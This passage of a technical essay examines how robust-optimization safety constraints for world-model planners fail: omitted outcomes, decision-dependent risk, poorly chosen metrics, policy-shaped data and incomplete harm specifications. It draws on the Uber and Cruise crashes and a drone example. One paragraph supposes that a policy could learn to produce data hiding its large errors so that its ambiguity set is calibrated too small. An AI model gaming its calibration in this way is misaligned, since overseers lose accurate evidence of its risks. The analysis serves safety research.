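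A model can also omit a possibility in some cases but not others. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was crossing a road with a bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB, the US accident investigator, the car's software predicted an object's path from its type and past movement. It treated unidentified objects as stationary and gave pedestrians no explicit goal unless they were near a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from a pedestrian's speed, but only while it kept classifying the object as a pedestrian, because it discarded the past movement whenever the classification changed. Fortune (2019) quotes the investigators as writing that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". An ambiguity set over pedestrians' paths could have included a crossing, but it would not have applied to a pedestrian whom the software had labelled as something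 else.

The best defense against omissions is a runtime check that stops the system when observations don't match the model. Such a check can detect that something is wrong without identifying it. The Cruise taxi had a check like this, which detected abnormal wheel slip about four seconds after the car started dragging the pedestrian. The car then began to slow down, although it still hadn't detected that anyone was there. Without the check, it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

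That check limited the harm but came too late to prevent it. A more sensitive check reacts sooner but causes more unnecessary stops, and designers often accept some delay to avoid them. Uber's software, for example, held back emergency braking for one second after it detected an emergency. When the harm is sudden and irreversible, observations may not contradict the model until the harm has occurred.

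Comparing a world model's predictions with observations can also test the wrong thing. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, points out that the assumptions behind a safety claim, such as good visibility or working sensors, are often not part of the world model. The comparison does not test these assumptions, so the system has to monitor them separately and work out what a change in them means for safety.

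### Plans that change the odds

Using a ball with a fixed centre and radius means assuming that the plan does not affect the random quantity. Suppose more thrust gets the drone to its destination sooner but also draws it towards the wall, so that a thrust of strength a adds 0.05a metres to every push. The planner recorded the gusts at almost no thrust and put a type 1 Wasserstein ball of radius 0.1 metres around them.

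At thrust strength a, every outcome moves by 0.05a metres, so the true distribution is 0.05a metres from the recorded one. Once a exceeds 2, the true distribution is outside the ball of distributions that the constraint covers. The ball is the same at every strength, so the constraint does not penalize thrust, and an optimizer rewarded for speed will use as much thrust as it can.

In this example, the type 1 ball requires a margin of 12.7 metres, which keeps the risk below the 1% cap until a reaches about 200, long after coverage is lost. A type infinity ball of the same radius requires only 2.43 metres, and the risk exceeds 1% as soon as a exceeds 2. The risk then reaches 2.7% at a = 10 and 7.7% at a = 20.

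Economists know this problem as the Lucas critique. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a statistical relationship estimated under one government policy may break down under another, because people adapt to the new policy. A government that uses the old relationship to optimize its policy then has the same problem as the drone's planner.

A decision-dependent ambiguity set allows for such responses. Luo and Mehrotra (2018), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Decision Dependent Ambiguity Sets*, replace 𝒫 with a set 𝒫(x) that changes with the plan x. One of their versions keeps the centre P₀ fixed and varies the radius:

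𝒫(x) = { P : W(P, P₀) ≤ r(x) }

For the drone, r(a) = 0.05a is enough, apart from an allowance for sampling error. With a type-infinity ball, the margin becomes 2.33 + 0.05a metres, so extra thrust now requires a wider detour. Other versions let the mean and covariance depend on the plan, which moves the centre as well.

These sets need two assumptions about the response. Luo and Mehrotra's main results assume a finite list of possible outcomes that is the same for every plan, so a plan can change the probabilities of those outcomes but cannot add a new one. The planner must also know r(x). Luo and Mehrotra suggest estimating such functions from past or trial decisions and extrapolating to other plans.

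Extrapolation is risky because optimization can favour strengths beyond those in the trials. Suppose the shift at strength a is really 0.025a² metres. In trials with strengths up to 2, the shift never exceeds the assumed radius of 0.05a, so the radius looks adequate. At a strength of 10, the shift is 2.5 metres, but the radius allows for only 0.5. With its margin of 2.83 metres, the drone then has a 37% risk of hitting the wall.

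Rahimian and Mehrotra (2026), in *On the Relevance of Incorporating Decision Dependence in Distributional Ambiguity*, measured how much decision-dependent sets help when the assumed response is right. In one problem, a seller set prices and stock levels for several products whose demand depended on the prices. In the other, a company chose where to open facilities, which changed demand nearby. Compared with fixed sets, decision-dependent sets lowered the actual cost by up to 11% in the first problem and up to 7% in the second. In the pricing problem, they also cut the gap between predicted and actual cost by up to 65%. The larger problems took 2 to 25 times as long to solve.

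The advantage grew with the effect of prices on average demand but hardly changed with their effect on the spread of demand. It is therefore a poor guide to rare harms, which can depend heavily on the spread. Rahimian and Mehrotra generated the test demand from the same response formula the planner assumed, so their results do not show how much a wrong formula would hurt performance.

Research on performative prediction, which studies predictions that influence what they predict, deals with that error directly. *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction* (Xue and Sun, 2024) puts an ambiguity set around the whole assumed response, so each decision has its own nominal distribution and set of alternatives. For the drone, this could mean a ball of radius 0.1 metres around the distribution of gusts shifted by 0.05a. If the true shift is 0.025a², the ball contains the true distribution only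 up to a strength of about 3.2.

The planner can instead limit how far the policy moves before collecting new data. In *Distributionally Robust Performative Optimization* (2024), the decision-maker re-optimizes in rounds, each time using the distribution from the previous round. If the shift is 0.05a and the thrust a rises by at most 2 per round, a ball of radius 0.1 metres around the latest distribution always contains the next one. If the shift is 0.025a², the first step, from 0 to 2, is safe, but the second moves the distribution by 0.3 metres, outside the ball. To choose a safe step size, the planner therefore also needs to know how quickly the distribution can change with thrust.

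Small steps also reduce performance. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026) explains that repeated re-optimization aims for a stable point, a decision that is best for the distribution it produces. This is generally not the best decision overall, because finding that one requires predicting the response to untried decisions. Bhamidipaty and colleagues similarly criticize algorithms that keep a policy close to past behaviour or penalize it for entering uncertain states. These methods reduce exploitation by giving up some of the ability to generalize that makes a world model useful.

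### Harms that the metric puts far away

A Wasserstein ball can leave out an ordinary event because the event counts as a large change in the chosen units. Suppose the drone's model always puts a crane at one building site, but on 5% of days the crane is at another site 300 metres away. A shortcut through the second site would hit the crane on those days.

With a type 1 radius of 0.1 metres, the ball allows the crane to move 300 metres with a probability of at most 0.1/300, or about 0.03%. The shortcut passes a 1% cap, although its true risk is 5%. A radius of 15 metres would include the true distribution, but if the same ball also covered the gusts, it would require a margin of about 1,500 metres from the wall.

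A better metric would reflect how the change happens. Moving a crane 300 metres takes one decision by a site manager, so the planner could treat any move of the crane as an equally large change and give such moves their own 5% limit. The shortcut would then fail, without changing the margin for gusts. But this requires knowing that crews move cranes and where they might put them. Without that knowledge, the planner would also reject every route past a place where a crane could stand.

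Learned world models make this harder because distances in them are measured between vectors produced by training, and nobody designed those vectors to reflect which changes happen easily or cause harm.

### Data that the policy has shaped

A policy affects the data used to check its model. Suppose the gusts have a true standard deviation of 1.5 metres, but the drone always lands before a gust that would push it more than 2 metres in either direction. The gusts it records have a standard deviation of about 1.02 metres, which seems to confirm the model's value of 1. More flights only shrink the ambiguity set around the wrong centre. If the optimizer later drops the landing rule because strong gusts never appear in the records, a drone with a margin of 2.33 metres will hit the wall on 6% of flights.

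The way past actions were chosen can also make the data misleading. If pilots used full thrust only on calm days, the records will link full thrust with weak gusts. Zou cites Judea Pearl's distinction between predicting what is likely to happen and working out what would happen if someone deliberately changed the conditions. An optimizer that chooses full thrust on every flight is making such a change, so it will meet stronger gusts than those recorded at full thrust.

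Data also depend on what people or systems reveal. Koopman recounts that Cruise did not volunteer to regulators that its taxi had dragged a pedestrian. Anyone who sizes an ambiguity set from reported incidents will choose too small a radius if the worst incidents go unreported. If a policy gets more reward under a small radius, and its training rewards it over several rounds of calibration, it has a similar incentive to produce data that show few large errors.

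Calibrating on independently collected data removes some of this influence. A weather mast records strong gusts whether or not the drone is flying, although it can't measure how the drone's own thrust changes the air. To learn that, the planner could use the procedure in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), which tries random decisions and fits a model of the response before optimizing. But random trials near the harm event can cause that harm.

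Bhamidipaty and colleagues propose RENEW, a method that gathers evidence without trials. It generates pairs of imagined trajectories where the model is most uncertain and collects judgments of which looks more realistic. On 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 such comparisons raised the share of transitions that the model predicted correctly from 87.6% to 97.2%. However, a simulated judge that knew the true dynamics made these comparisons. The method is also meant for obvious errors, such as an agent passing through a wall. A person would not notice that a model makes strong gusts half as frequent as they really are.

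### Harms missing from the specification

The worst-case harm probability counts only outcomes in the harm event. If that event includes the drone hitting the wall but not injuring people below, a low flight over a crowded path counts as safe, even if the model correctly predicts the injuries. Enlarging the ambiguity set may make injuries more likely, because a wider margin from the wall can push the drone closer to the crowd.

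A theorem in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows why an error in the reward function needs its own remedy. Whenever a wrong model reverses the order of two policies, some wrong reward function would also reverse them under the true model, but the converse is false. For example, if the designer wants one action but the reward function gives a higher reward for another, it ranks the policies in the wrong order. Because this reward depends only on the action, no change to the model's transition probabilities can correct or reproduce the mistake.

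The Cruise crash involved this kind of error too. The taxi pulled over to reach a "minimal risk condition". Koopman notes that this industry term means only a stable, stopped state, not necessarily the one with the lowest risk. Under a specification that defined every parked car as safe, the taxi's final position would have counted as safe even though the pedestrian was still under the car.

The main response is to examine the specification more closely. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions. ARIA's programme is funding tools that show human reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. The specification can still omit a harm that the reviewers don't think of and the tools don't find. A very broad harm event, such as any injury to anyone, omits less, but it is harder to define formally and may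 leave no plan that satisfies the constraint.

Limiting the policy's reach helps because it does not require a list of harms. If a drone keeps to routes with a long record, any harms it causes will mostly be of kinds already in that record. But the limit also rules out new routes that would be safer.

### Would a larger radius be enough?

A larger radius could restore coverage for the thrust, the crane and the filtered wind records, because in each case the model can describe the actual outcome and only the probability it assigns to that outcome is wrong. The protective belt of Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues also guards against unidentified errors but, like a KL ball, it excludes any outcome that every theory rules out.

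A total variation ball can also cover harm from causes that nobody has modelled, if the model includes "harm from any cause" as an outcome. A radius of 0.5% then allows for an extra 0.5% risk from such causes, but it adds the same amount to every plan. If unmodelled causes produce harm on 0.1% of flights along one route and 3% along another, this radius covers only the first route and does not steer the optimizer towards it. A radius of 3% would cover both, but no plan could then meet a 1% cap. The planner could use a larger radius for less familiar plans, which would favour the first route if it were the familiar one, but someone would have to judge how much larger the radius should be.

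The opposing view is that no distance usefully measures structural error. Roman Frigg, Leonard Smith, Erica Thompson and colleagues defend a strong version, arguing that even the slightest structural error in a nonlinear model undermines the probabilities it gives for decisions. Thompson named this the hawkmoth effect. If they are right, a planner could not justify a small radius on the grounds that the model's structure is nearly correct.

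Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, reply that the mathematics does not support such a general claim. The claim relies on theorems about structural stability. A system is structurally unstable if some arbitrarily small change to its equations alters its behaviour qualitatively, but this can be true even if most small changes have no such effect and the resulting errors are small. The solar system is structurally unstable, yet astronomers predict its motion well. Nabergall and colleagues accept that leaving out a process can matter a great deal. For example, adding chemical reactions on polar clouds to an atmospheric model produces the ozone hole, which no change in the starting conditions would have done. They conclude that modellers have to examine the evidence case by case.

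There is often no natural way to measure the distance between two sets of equations. This is less of a problem for ambiguity sets, because they compare predicted distributions. For example, two atmospheric models, one with cloud reactions and one without, predict distributions of ozone levels that are a definite distance apart. But the planner can calculate that distance only after someone has written the second model. Knowing that a process may be missing is not enough to set the radius of the ambiguity set.

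Mismatches between the model and existing data can help a planner size the ambiguity set, provided that the planner does not tune them away. *A Self-Diagnosing Structural Error-Aware Parameter Estimation Method for Earth System Models* (2026) warns that fitting a model to observations it cannot reproduce can distort its parameters to compensate for the structural error. The proposed method leaves those observations out of the fit, but a planner who does this should still use them to size the set, because they show how wrong the model's structure has already been. These observations do not measure the model's error for a hazard that has not yet affected the data.
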